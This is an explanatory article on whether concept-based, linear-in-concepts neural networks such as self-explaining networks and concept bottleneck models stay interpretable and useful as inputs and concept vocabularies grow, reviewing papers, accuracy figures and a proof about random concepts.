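# Concept-level explanations at scale: can models that are linear in concepts stay useful for high-dimensional data?

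## Why long lists of feature weights are hard to use

Concept-based explanation is a machine learning approach that explains a model's prediction through concepts, which are properties a person can recognise and name, such as striped wings in a photograph of a bird or a formal tone in a letter. The model represents a concept as a number or as a direction (a particular pattern across many of its internal numbers). The concept's activation is a number that measures how strongly it is present in a given input. The approach belongs to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Many interpretability methods are post hoc, meaning that someone trains a network for accuracy and then applies a separate tool to explain it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these methods with networks whose structure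 produces an explanation along with the prediction.

Some networks of this second type have a linear-concept architecture. Their output score is a sum of contributions, one from each concept. A concept's contribution is its activation times a weight, and it can raise or lower the score. The design copies the form of a very simple statistical model, in the hope that people can read and correct a large network much as they would a short formula. Researchers have built such models for handwritten digits, with a handful of concepts, and in 2026 for a language model, with about a hundred thousand, where that hope is much harder to defend.

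### The linear model as a standard of readability

A linear model computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where each x is a feature of the input, each w is that feature's weight and b is a constant. Suppose a lender scores applicants on five features, sets b to zero and refuses anyone whose score falls below zero. For one invented applicant the sum looks like this:

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
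|---|---|---|---|
| Years since first account | 10 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Late payments | 2 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Debt as a share of income | 0.5 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| Income, in tens of thousands | 4 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Accounts in good standing | 6 | +0.1 | +0.6 |

The total is −1.2, so the lender refuses the loan. A loan officer can check the arithmetic by hand. She can also see that the late payments lowered the score the most, and that with one late payment instead of two, the applicant would have scored +0.3 and got the loan.

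*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives three reasons for calling a linear model interpretable. Its features are clearly anchored in observation because they were measured. Each weight gives the size and sign of a feature's effect. The terms are added together, so a reader can judge each feature's effect separately. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model, citing interpretability as a motive.

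Even five weights need careful reading. The debt ratio has the largest weight in the table, but the late payments count against the applicant more because the two features run on different scales. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that the weights describe a linear model completely, but that ranking features by weight assumes they are on a common scale. Weights also depend on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) disputes treating linear models as a "gold standard" of interpretability, because the usual arguments rest on words like "simple" and "easy" that people define differently.

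These problems are manageable with five features. An analyst can rescale the inputs and check all ten pairs of features for correlations that might distort a weight, but she cannot keep doing this as the list grows.

### From five features to 150,528

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. A linear model that scores such photographs for the presence of a woodpecker has one weight for each value. Like the lender's model, it uses measured features and signed weights, its terms add up, and all of them are open to inspection. But a person reading one weight per second would need almost 42 hours to read them all, and the analyst checking pairs of features would have more than eleven billion pairs to check.

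Each entry in the list means little on its own, so more time to read it would not help much. The red value at row 112, column 87 belongs to a wing in one photograph and to the sky in the next, and the model applies the same weight to both. If the bird moves a few pixels to the left, contributions change throughout the list, although a person would see no relevant difference between the two pictures. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, also observes that individual pixels give no useful clue to a model's decision on their own. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add that explanations built on raw, high-dimensional inputs are often noisy, react to artefacts too faint for people to see, and can change even when the input is only shifted by a constant.

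Shortening the list doesn't work either. If all the contributions were similar in size, the ten largest would make up less than 0.01% of the total.

Lipton divides model transparency into several notions. A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it converges to a unique solution. Linear models keep their advantage over deep networks in algorithmic transparency at any size. They lose simulatability when they have very many features, and decomposability when the features are heavily engineered or anonymous. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but hardly anyone would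 consider the time needed for 150,528 multiplications by hand reasonable. He concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable, and that a linear model with enough features may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Lipton counts raw inputs as intuitively meaningful, while the review holds that single pixels mean nothing to a person. Both can be right, because anyone can say what a pixel's red value measures, but nobody can say why that value should count towards "woodpecker". Lipton also observes that linear models often match the accuracy of deep ones only when people give them elaborate, hand-built features, which make the models harder to understand part by part. Moving away from raw inputs therefore has a drawback, because a computed feature, unlike a pixel, may not be exactly what its label describes.

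### Concepts in place of inputs

The proposed remedy is to use a neural network to turn the 150,528 pixel values into a much smaller set of concept activations, and then take the weighted sum over those. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that this is closer to how people look at pictures. We see strokes, textures and shapes, and a doctor examining an image for cancer looks at whether the tissue is rugged, irregular or elongated. Ji and colleagues note that many self-interpretable image models similarly assign contributions to a small set of extracted feature maps, then approximately project the result back onto the pixels.

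Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining neural network (SENN), a recurring design in this literature, combines concepts linearly, using weights it computes separately for each input. A penalty during training discourages the weights from changing sharply between similar inputs, so the network behaves roughly like an ordinary linear model around any one input.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts named concepts and then predicts the answer from them, usually with fixed linear weights. An expert who sees a wrong concept activation can therefore overwrite it and get a new answer.

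A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to represent the internal activations of another, already trained model as a few active features from a large dictionary. The features have no labels, so someone has to work out which concept, if any, each one represents.

Most people would have no use for knowing exactly how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Replacing 150,528 pixels with 10,000 concepts may not be any more useful to them, because each entry is easier to read but there are still 10,000 of them. Concepts help only if they are few, they mean what their names suggest, and seeing them lets people do something worthwhile.

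The SENN paper addresses the first condition in its definition of a self-explaining model, which requires the number of concepts to be small so that the explanations stay easy to understand. How small depends on the application.

The condition about meaning can fail when a concept's activation carries information that its name does not describe, which researchers call leakage. For example, a number labelled "striped wings" might also encode the colour of the background, and the final sum would use both. The condition can also fail in models that have a residual, a part of the prediction that bypasses the concepts. Designers may add a residual to recover accuracy, but a person who reads only the concepts then misses what it contributes.

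### Input dimension, vocabulary and explanation length

Arguments about whether concept explanations "scale" often slide between different numbers. The input dimension counts the raw values that go into the model. The size of the concept vocabulary, k, counts all the concepts the model can use. The explanation length, s, counts the concepts a person is shown for one prediction. In a plain linear model whose reader sees everything, these are one and the same number, which is probably why people run them together. A concept layer pulls them apart, as the made-up last row shows:

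| Model | Input dimension | k | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's score | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Linear model on pixels | 150,528 | 150,528 | 150,528 |
| Concept model showing its top five | 150,528 | 10,000 | 5 |

Lipton makes a parallel distinction for decision trees, models that reach an answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions. A tree may have thousands of nodes while any single case passes through only a dozen, so understanding the whole tree can become much harder without one decision becoming much harder to follow. Similarly, a reader who wants to know what a concept model might do on new inputs has to consider all k concepts, but she only has to read s of them to see why it labelled one photograph a woodpecker. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask for a small k to keep explanations digestible, they assume that the reader sees every concept. If she sees only s of them, a large k no longer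 forces a long explanation of a single prediction.

Shortening a list of concept weights leaves some concepts out, so the coverage of the remaining ones matters. Coverage is the share of an output score that a given set of concepts accounts for. The set can be the concepts a person is shown or the whole concept layer, which may itself not account for the full score if the model has a residual. Even when the layer has complete coverage, a five-item explanation drawn from it may cover very little.

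Measuring coverage also requires deciding how to treat signs. In the lender's table, late payments contributed −3.0 to a total score of −1.2, which is 250 per cent of the score, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel out. One way to avoid this is to add up the sizes of the contributions and ignore their signs, which makes late payments 3.0 out of 8.8, or about a third.

CBM research also uses the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero concept weights per class in the model's last layer. If a model has a vocabulary of 1,000 concepts and an NEC of 10, the complete sum for a class has ten concept terms on average, few enough to show without truncation.

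### What makes an explanation actionable

The last of the three conditions, that something worth doing follows from the explanation, is the hardest to pin down. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call a piece of interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability itself. They count as actions only decisions that people would not have taken otherwise. One of their examples is the radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features and has no use for a report of which pixels were active. (There is an older sense of the word, in which an explanation is actionable if it shows a loan applicant what to change in order to be accepted next time. That is a matter of changing the applicant's circumstances, and the model stays as it is.)

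An explanation of a concept-based model is actionable if it lets a person predict, correct or debug the model better than she could without it. Each of these improvements can be tested.

In a prediction test, people see some explanations and then say what they think the model will do with a new or altered input. The loan officer passes if she works out that one fewer late payment would change a refusal to an acceptance.

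Correction means changing the model's behaviour through its concepts. An intervention is a manual change to a concept's activation, intended to change the output; when the model is a text generator, researchers call this steering. Orgad and colleagues also want unrelated behaviour to stay the same, since broad side effects suggest that the supposed concept served several functions. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, adds that a method has to specify exactly which object the person is modifying. Lowering the activation of "striped wings" in one photograph corrects the output for that photograph, while lowering the concept's weight changes the score of every photograph with striped wings, including those the model already got right. The paper also cites user research in which explanations could frustrate people if they offered no means of control.

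Debugging a model means looking for faults that accuracy figures do not reveal. Lipton describes a model by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that kept asthma patients alive. A doctor has a good chance of catching this error if she sees a negative weight next to the word "asthma", but she would have almost no chance if it were in a few thousand pixel weights of a chest X-ray model.

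"Better than she could without it" is a demanding standard, because people have other ways to improve a model. Researchers usually compare interpretability methods with one another. Orgad and colleagues want them to compare these methods with ordinary tools, such as rewording the prompt or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). They also distinguish understandability from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. The woodpecker model's 150,528 weights are perfectly faithful, but they would still fail all three tests.

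## How a self-explaining network predicts from concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's SENN consists of two neural networks and an addition. The first network, the concept encoder h, takes an input x and returns k concept activations. The second, the weight network θ, takes the same input and returns a weight for each concept. The output score is the sum of the products:

f(x) = Σ θ(x)ᵢ h(x)ᵢ = θ(x)₁h(x)₁ + θ(x)₂h(x)₂ + … + θ(x)ₖh(x)ₖ

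Suppose a SENN with three concepts scores one photograph for "woodpecker":

| Concept | Activation h(x)ᵢ | Weight θ(x)ᵢ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped wings | 0.9 | 2.0 | +1.8 |
| Webbed feet | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Tree trunk | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.05 |

The score is 1.65, nearly all of it from the striped wings. It is calculated as in the lender's table, but these weights apply only to this photograph. For the next photograph, θ might give striped wings a weight of 1.2.

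Because a SENN's weights depend on the input, the same concept can matter more for one input than for another. A lender might want a late payment to count heavily against an applicant with one year of credit history and hardly at all against someone with twenty. An ordinary linear model lowers both applicants' scores by the same amount, say 1.5 points. A SENN could subtract 3 points from the first applicant's score and half a point from the second's, and still explain each score as a short sum.

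When there are several classes, each has its own weight for every concept. A model that sorts digits into ten classes using three concepts computes 30 weights per image and picks the class with the highest score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest showing a person only the weights for the predicted class.

### The five conditions

They define a self-explaining model somewhat more generally, as f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x)), where g is a function that combines the contributions. The definition has five conditions:

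- **P1:** g is monotone and completely additively separable, so each contribution enters on its own and concepts do not multiply one another.
- **P2:** g never falls when a contribution rises.
- **P3:** θ is "locally difference bounded" by h. Around every input x₀ there is a neighbourhood and a constant L such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for every x in it. In words, if two similar inputs have similar concept activations, they must also have similar weights.
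- **P4:** each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
- **P5:** k is small.

A plain sum satisfies P1 and P2, and all the SENN experiments use one. P3 requires special training. The paper leaves P4 and P5 to the application, so the definition includes no test of whether people can understand the concepts and no upper limit on k. A model with 10,000 concepts could satisfy P1 to P3.

### Why the weights need a penalty

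Without P3, the weight network could contain any other network. For any function F, setting θ₁(x) = F(x)/h₁(x) and all the other weights to zero makes the sum equal F exactly, as long as the first activation is never zero. In the woodpecker example, weights of 1.83, 0 and 0 also give a score of 1.65, with striped wings as the only contributor. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that an unconstrained model of this kind is no more interpretable than any deep network.

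Their remedy is to make each weight behave like a slope, so that a weight of 2.0 means the score rises by about 0.2 when the activation rises by 0.1. They add a stability penalty to the training objective:

L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

The gradient ∇f(x) measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each input value. The encoder's Jacobian, J_h(x), measures how each concept responds to those changes. Multiplying the Jacobian by the weights gives the gradient the score would have if the weights did not change with the input. The penalty is the size of the difference between this gradient and ∇f(x). By the product rule, it equals ‖Σ h(x)ᵢ∇θ(x)ᵢ‖, which is zero when the weights are constant.

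Suppose someone retouches the photograph slightly, and the striped-wings activation rises from 0.9 to 1.0. If the weights stay the same, the score rises to 1.85. If the retouching also lowers the first weight from 2.0 to 1.5, the score falls to 1.35. The original table explained the original score correctly, but a reader relying on it would have predicted a rise. During training, the penalty discourages such shifts in the weights.

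The penalty does not rule out large changes in the weights. It applies to a sum, so two weights can both change a lot if their effects cancel out. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the penalty a proxy because they could not enforce the slope condition directly. A setting called λ determines how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

The penalty also lets the concept encoder change abruptly. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) trained a SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits and searched for small alterations that would change its explanation without changing its answer. They could alter a 9 so that the network still classified it as a 9 and the weights hardly moved, but the concept activations resembled those of a 2. P3 permits this because it only limits how far the weights move relative to the concepts.

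### How the network learns its concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prefer concepts supplied by experts. When no such concepts are available, the network has to learn its own from unlabelled features of the data, and they want these concepts to have three properties. Fidelity means that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input. Diversity means that a few concepts with little overlap are enough to describe any one input. Grounding means that a person can understand each concept immediately.

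For fidelity, they make the encoder h the first half of an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. For diversity, they add a sparsity term that pushes most activations towards zero. The complete training loss is

L = L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂)

where L_y measures classification errors against the correct label y, L_h is the concept loss, x̂ is the rebuilt input and ξ is the strength of the concept loss.

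None of these terms measures grounding. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola address it after training by showing the few training examples that most activate each concept. The viewer has to work out what the examples have in common.

Aman Hussain, Chris Hoenes, Ivan Bardarov and a fellow graduate student rebuilt SENN from scratch and, in their blog post *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, criticized both the sparsity term and the displays. Sparsity limits how many concepts are active at once but doesn't stop them from overlapping, and a single concept for digits might mix stroke thickness with roundness. Showing the examples that activate a concept most is also somewhat arbitrary, since those that activate it least could suggest a different reading. The students tried an autoencoder that encourages concepts to vary independently, which helped, though some of the resulting concepts still overlapped.

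### What the experiments tested

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SENN on two image datasets, MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes). They also tested it on COMPAS, which contains people's demographic features and a commercial product's scores for their risk of reoffending, and on several standard tabular datasets from the UCI repository.

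| Data | What the sum ran over | SENN accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Learned concepts | 98.7% to 99.11% | Close to a similar ordinary network |
| CIFAR-10 | Learned concepts | 78.56% | On par with ordinary networks of that size |
| COMPAS | Raw features | 82.02% | 78.54% for logistic regression |

The higher MNIST figure comes from a model without the stability penalty (λ = 0), and the lower one from a model with the strongest penalty tested (λ = 1). Making the weights stable therefore lowered accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points on this easy task. The students reached similar accuracies on MNIST and COMPAS, but as they strengthened the penalty, accuracy fell considerably faster than the paper reports.

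COMPAS is the only dataset in the table that includes a linear model for comparison. SENN beats it by about 3.5 points, which suggests that input-dependent weights help. But the COMPAS and UCI models had no concept encoder and used the raw features directly (h(x) = x), so their results are not evidence about learned concepts.

The learned concepts were fairly crude. In the paper's illustrated MNIST model, one concept seems to respond to diagonal strokes, mostly from 7s, and another to stylised 2s. On CIFAR-10, the concepts captured dominant colours and patterns, such as stripes and vertical lines. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show a photograph of a deer that the network labelled a ship, and the contributions suggest that the blue background counted against "deer". Debugging should turn up this sort of fault, although this is a single example that they chose.

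They looked at the figures to judge whether people could read the explanations, and did not run a user study. The students struggled to find explanations from their own version that made sense, and considered the good ones unrepresentative.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did measure two other properties, faithfulness and stability. To test faithfulness, they removed features or concepts one at a time and checked whether removing those with the largest weights lowered the predicted probability most. SENN has an advantage in this test, because removing a concept from a sum changes the score by exactly that concept's contribution. To test stability, they searched for the nearby input that changed the explanation most. SENN was much more stable than popular post hoc tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate the importance of features from outside the model. However, they divided the change in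 SENN's explanation by the change in its concepts, and the change in the other explanations by the change in the raw input, so the results are not strictly comparable.

In the peer reviews that the conference NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, one reviewer raised a more basic objection, that computing the weights with a neural network "just moves the uninterpretability" to another place. The same reviewer complained that the explanation holds only in a very small region around the current input, whereas people want to know how that input compares with the rest of the data. The first objection is partly right. The contributions add up to the score, so an observer can see how much each concept counted, but not why striped wings had a weight of 2.0 in this photograph and 1.2 in the next, because that calculation takes place inside θ. The designers also put most of the model's capacity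 in θ. In the CIFAR-10 model, the weight network has five convolutional layers (the layers that detect patterns in an image), and the concept encoder has two.

### Fixed weights and weights that change

The reviewer's second complaint becomes more serious as a model grows. In a concept bottleneck model with fixed weights, a person can learn once that striped wings add 2.0 points to "woodpecker" and use that fact for every photograph. The complete model is a table with one row per concept and one column per class. A large table takes a long time to study, but it stays the same for every input. A SENN produces a new table for each input, so there is no global table to learn. Someone who has studied a hundred explanations has seen a hundred sets of weights, and the stability penalty gives her reason to expect similar weights only for inputs very close to those hundred.

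This also affects how an engineer can correct the model. If she thinks tree trunks count for too much, she can lower one number in a model with fixed weights. In a SENN, the weight network computes that number, so she would have to retrain the network or override its output for each new photograph.

Ji and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of global coefficients, which measure a feature's general importance, and local coefficients, which measure its importance for one case. They add that a model with global coefficients usually reduces to an ordinary linear model. They also note that several later SENN designs dropped the framework's gradient-based penalty.

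A network can also generate weights that do not depend on the input. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), for example, uses a network to compute each concept's weights from a numerical encoding of the concept's text, so every image gets the same weights for a given set of concepts. The generating network does not grow with the number of concepts, and users can introduce a new set of concepts after training. However, each added concept still lengthens the table of weights that a person would have to read.

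For SENN, the number of concepts affects the computation as well as the reader. The weight network needs k outputs for each class. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025), which applies SENN to sharing out the capacity of a mobile network, writes these outputs as a matrix with a row for each class and a column for each concept. The encoder's Jacobian has an entry for every pair of a concept and an input value. Both grow quickly:

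| Model | Weights per image | Jacobian entries per image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 concepts, 10 classes, 28 × 28 grey pixels | 50 | 3,920 |
| 100 concepts, 1,000 classes, 224 × 224 colour pixels | 100,000 | About 15 million |
| 10,000 concepts, 1,000 classes, 224 × 224 colour pixels | 10 million | About 1.5 billion |

The last layer of SENN's CIFAR-10 weight network takes 128 inputs. With the same input width, the model in the bottom row would need about 1.3 billion parameters in that layer alone. The Jacobian is less of an obstacle than its size suggests, because software can compute its product with the weights without storing the full matrix. The software still has to compute this product for each class on every training image, then differentiate the result again to train the network.

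People also have to work out what each learned concept represents, which in the largest case means looking at 10,000 sets of example images. In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024) report major limitations in visualising and understanding unlabelled concepts, especially with large images. They connect the concepts to an image generator so a person can turn one concept up or down and see how the picture changes.

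### Taking built-in explanations to ImageNet

In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2022), Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues removed SENN's weight network because they considered it too large for the deep models people use in practice. They reported what they believed were the first results for built-in concept explanations on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

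Their model starts with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which makes the main prediction in the usual way. A single extra layer converts the classifier's internal features into concept activations, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. Another single layer, with fixed weights, predicts the class from those activations. During training, a decoder rebuilds the image from the concepts, much as in SENN, and a "fidelity loss" penalises disagreement between the concept-based prediction and the main one.

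The savings are substantial. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 6.9 seconds, against 11.3 for SENN and 4.2 for a concept bottleneck model. Accuracy also improved:

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| SENN | 84.50% | 58.55% |
| Sarkar and colleagues, main prediction | 91.68% | 65.09% |
| Sarkar and colleagues, concepts alone | 90.86% | 59.73% |
| Agreement between their two predictions | 99.11% | 90.22% |

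The 65.09% on ImageNet is the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, whose prediction does not pass through the concepts. When the prediction is made from the concepts, accuracy drops to 59.73%, about one point above SENN. (Another table in the paper gives this figure as 58.73%, which would make the two practically equal.) Most of the improvement over SENN on ImageNet therefore comes from predicting without the concepts.

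In SENN, the concepts' contributions add up to the score that determines the answer, whereas in Sarkar and colleagues' model they add up to the score of a second classifier, trained to agree with the one that gives the answer. The two classifiers disagree on fewer than one in a hundred CIFAR-10 images but on almost one in ten ImageNet images, and when they disagree, the concepts explain an answer that the model did not give.

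Sarkar and colleagues also set the strongest concepts to zero and predicted from the rest. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 34.52%, compared with 43.91% for SENN. They take the lower accuracy as evidence that their concepts matter more to the concept-based prediction. They did not test whether people could use the explanations. Judging from the example images, each CIFAR-10 concept seems to correspond to a single class, and telling someone that a picture is a cat because the cat-like concept is active explains little. The ImageNet concepts look more useful because related classes share them. For example, one covers the faces of cheetahs, tigers and other cats.

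### Two later designs

Successors from 2025 tackle the same problem from opposite ends, one with very few concepts and the other with thousands.

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, want explanations short enough not to overload the reader. They argue that models like SENN lose accuracy when they use few concepts, because a single number per concept carries too little information. Their model gives each concept a yes-or-no activation and an embedding, a list of numbers that can record further details. For the concept "vehicle", the embedding might hold its colour and size. A small network computes the concept's weight for each class from the embedding, and each class's score is the sum of the weights of the concepts that are present.

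De Santis and colleagues tested the model with 15 concepts on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 30 on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). It was more accurate than SENN and the other interpretable models on every dataset, and came close to ordinary networks. However, the extra information goes into the weights, so a reader might see that "vehicle" contributed 1.4 to the prediction for one photograph and 0.3 for another without learning that the difference was due to colour. De Santis and colleagues also ran a study in which 72 people picked out, matched and named concepts from example images. These tasks test whether people recognise the concepts, which SENN's designers never checked, but not whether they can predict what the model will do.

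*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts into an image classifier and keeps only the 8, 16 or 32 strongest concepts at each position in the image. The rest of the prediction uses only these concepts. The classifier consists of B-cos layers, each of which acts as a linear transformation whose weights depend on the input. A stack of such layers is also an input-dependent linear transformation, so each class score is an exact sum of concept contributions, as in SENN. The weights come from the classifier's own layers, so *FaCT* doesn't need a separate network with k outputs per class.

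Adding the concept layer to B-cos networks lowered their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. This is a much better result for scale than those of SENN or Sarkar and colleagues, because here the concepts produce the actual prediction. The exact sum does not guarantee that a weight is also a slope, though, so a reader can't safely use the weight to predict what a stronger activation would do. In a study by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable the concepts looked and scored them well above the network's ordinary internal channels, but these volunteers did not have to predict the model's behaviour either.

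Such a model can make errors easy to understand. When the paper's network mistakes a basketball game for volleyball, its explanation shows that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs support both answers. But a prediction may depend on too many concepts to read easily. For a picture of a school bus, the concept for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the score. If the other concepts contributed similar amounts, a person would have to read twelve of them to account for half of it.

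## How many concepts a task needs, and what a wide concept layer lets through

*FaCT* fixes the size of its vocabulary in advance, so its results don't show how many concepts the task needed. Concept bottleneck models offer better evidence, because researchers have built many of them for the same two datasets, a small one of birds and the much larger ImageNet. These models also show that a large vocabulary has a drawback besides the time it takes to read, because a model with a wide enough concept layer can be accurate even if its concepts mean nothing.

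### From 200 bird species to 1,000 classes

The bird dataset CUB contains almost 12,000 photographs of 200 species, which people have labelled with 312 attributes such as wing colour and bill shape. Koh and colleagues, who coined the term "concept bottleneck model" (CBM) in 2020, used hand-labelled concepts like these. ImageNet has no such labels, so later designs generate their concepts automatically. Label-free CBM (LF-CBM, 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to describe each class and pools the descriptions into one list of concepts. It then uses CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches a picture, to judge which concepts a photograph contains. LaBo (2023) also combines a language model with CLIP, but keeps a separate list for each class.

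Two designs from 2026 try to use fewer concepts. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PS-CBM. GPT-4o lists concepts after seeing each class's name and a few example photographs, and the method merges those that respond to nearly the same images, so related classes share concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-CBM, which starts from a working image classifier. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's internal features, has GPT-4.1 name each feature from example images, and builds a bottleneck model from the named concepts.

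The last column of this table gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses the same image features without any concepts:

| Dataset | Model | Year | k | Last layer (k × classes) | Accuracy | Without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Labelled attributes, after Koh | 2020 | 312 | 62,400 | 81.3% | – |
| CUB | LF-CBM | 2023 | 208 | 41,600 | 71.1% | 76.7% |
| CUB | LaBo | 2023 | About 10,000 | 2 million | 66.8% | 67.4% |
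| CUB | PS-CBM | 2026 | About 500 | 100,000 | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| CUB | M-CBM | 2026 | 278 | 55,600 | 74.2% | 76.7% |
| ImageNet | LF-CBM | 2023 | 4,523 | 4.5 million | 69.1% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet | LaBo | 2023 | About 50,000 | 50 million | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet | PS-CBM | 2026 | About 2,400 | 2.4 million | 74.0% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet | M-CBM | 2026 | 2,648 | 2.6 million | 73.6% | 76.2% |

The rows come from different experiments, so comparing each model with the last column of its own row is safer than comparing it with the other models. For the first row, Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, reconstructed the 2020 design using features from a large CLIP network, which probably explains the high accuracy. De Santis and colleagues averaged the LF-CBM and M-CBM figures over models with shorter and longer explanations. Zhao and colleagues tested LaBo and PS-CBM on weaker image features.

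The vocabulary sizes marked "about" are calculated from an efficiency score that Zhao and colleagues report for each model. The score is accuracy divided by (log_q k)^0.25, where k is the vocabulary size and q is the smallest number of yes-or-no answers that could tell all the classes apart. For CUB, q is 8, because eight answers have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. For ImageNet, q is 10.

Eight concepts could in principle identify 200 bird species, but only if they divided up the species like the digits of a binary number, and nobody has names for eight visible properties that do this. An ordinary concept such as "orange bill" applies to a few species and does little to distinguish the others. Zhao and colleagues also varied how many concepts a class could have to itself. Accuracy rose sharply when they raised the limit from zero to one, and hardly changed beyond two. If each new class needs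 about one concept of its own, the number of concepts has to grow with the number of classes. M-CBM uses 73 concepts for seven types of skin lesion, 278 for the birds and 2,648 for ImageNet, which loosely fits this pattern. A language model has far more possible outputs than ImageNet has classes, and the 2026 language model has about a hundred thousand concepts.

A larger concept vocabulary doesn't guarantee a more accurate model. Across 11 datasets, PS-CBM averaged 78.3% accuracy with 545 concepts, while LaBo averaged 72.8% with 7,900.

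A single photograph needs far fewer concepts than the whole dataset. In the sparse autoencoders behind M-CBM, about 8 features were active per bird photograph and about 39 per ImageNet photograph. These were enough to keep roughly 98% and 97% of the original classifiers' accuracy, respectively.

These vocabularies give the last layer so many weights that the whole model is hard to understand. LaBo has about 50,000 weights for each ImageNet class, a third as many as the 150,528 in a linear model on pixels. PS-CBM has about 2,400 per class, which would take 40 minutes to read at one weight per second, and there are 1,000 classes. Most recent designs set more than half of these weights to zero, but doing so creates other difficulties.

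Labelling also gets more expensive. De Santis and colleagues spent about $0.14 per concept to label up to 1,000 images with GPT-4.1, so labelling M-CBM's ImageNet vocabulary cost around $370. They estimate that checking every ImageNet photograph for every concept with an object detector would take 300 days on one graphics processor.

### Why random concepts can be enough

A concept bottleneck model usually starts with a backbone, a trained network that turns a photograph into a list z of d numbers. The concept layer then computes k concept scores from that list. In many designs it is a single matrix A with k rows and d columns, so that

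c = Az.

An ordinary image classifier applies a linear formula, w·z + b, directly to the backbone's output z. The question is whether a formula using only the concept scores can give the same answer.

It can if A has rank d, which means that two different lists z never produce the same concept scores. In that case there is a matrix A⁺ that undoes the concept layer, so that A⁺A leaves every z unchanged. Therefore

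w·z = w·(A⁺Az) = w·(A⁺c) = v·c, where v = (A⁺)ᵀw.

The weights v, applied to the concepts, give exactly the same score as w applied to the backbone. The matrix can have rank d only if k is at least d. When k is at least d, a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution has rank d with probability 1.

Take a backbone with two outputs, z₁ and z₂, and a classifier that computes 3z₁ + z₂. Let the first concept score be z₁ + z₂ and the second z₁ − z₂. Giving the concepts weights of 2 and 1 produces

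2(z₁ + z₂) + 1(z₁ − z₂) = 3z₁ + z₂,

which is the original classifier. We could name the two concepts "striped wings" and "webbed feet", or "Tuesday" and "loud music", and the accuracy would be the same.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove this result and extend it to narrower layers. For a random matrix with k smaller than d, the expected squared error in the score is at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖²,

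where λ measures how widely the backbone's outputs vary. The limit on the error shrinks steadily as concepts are added, and reaches zero at k = d. With half as many random concepts as backbone outputs, it has already fallen by half.

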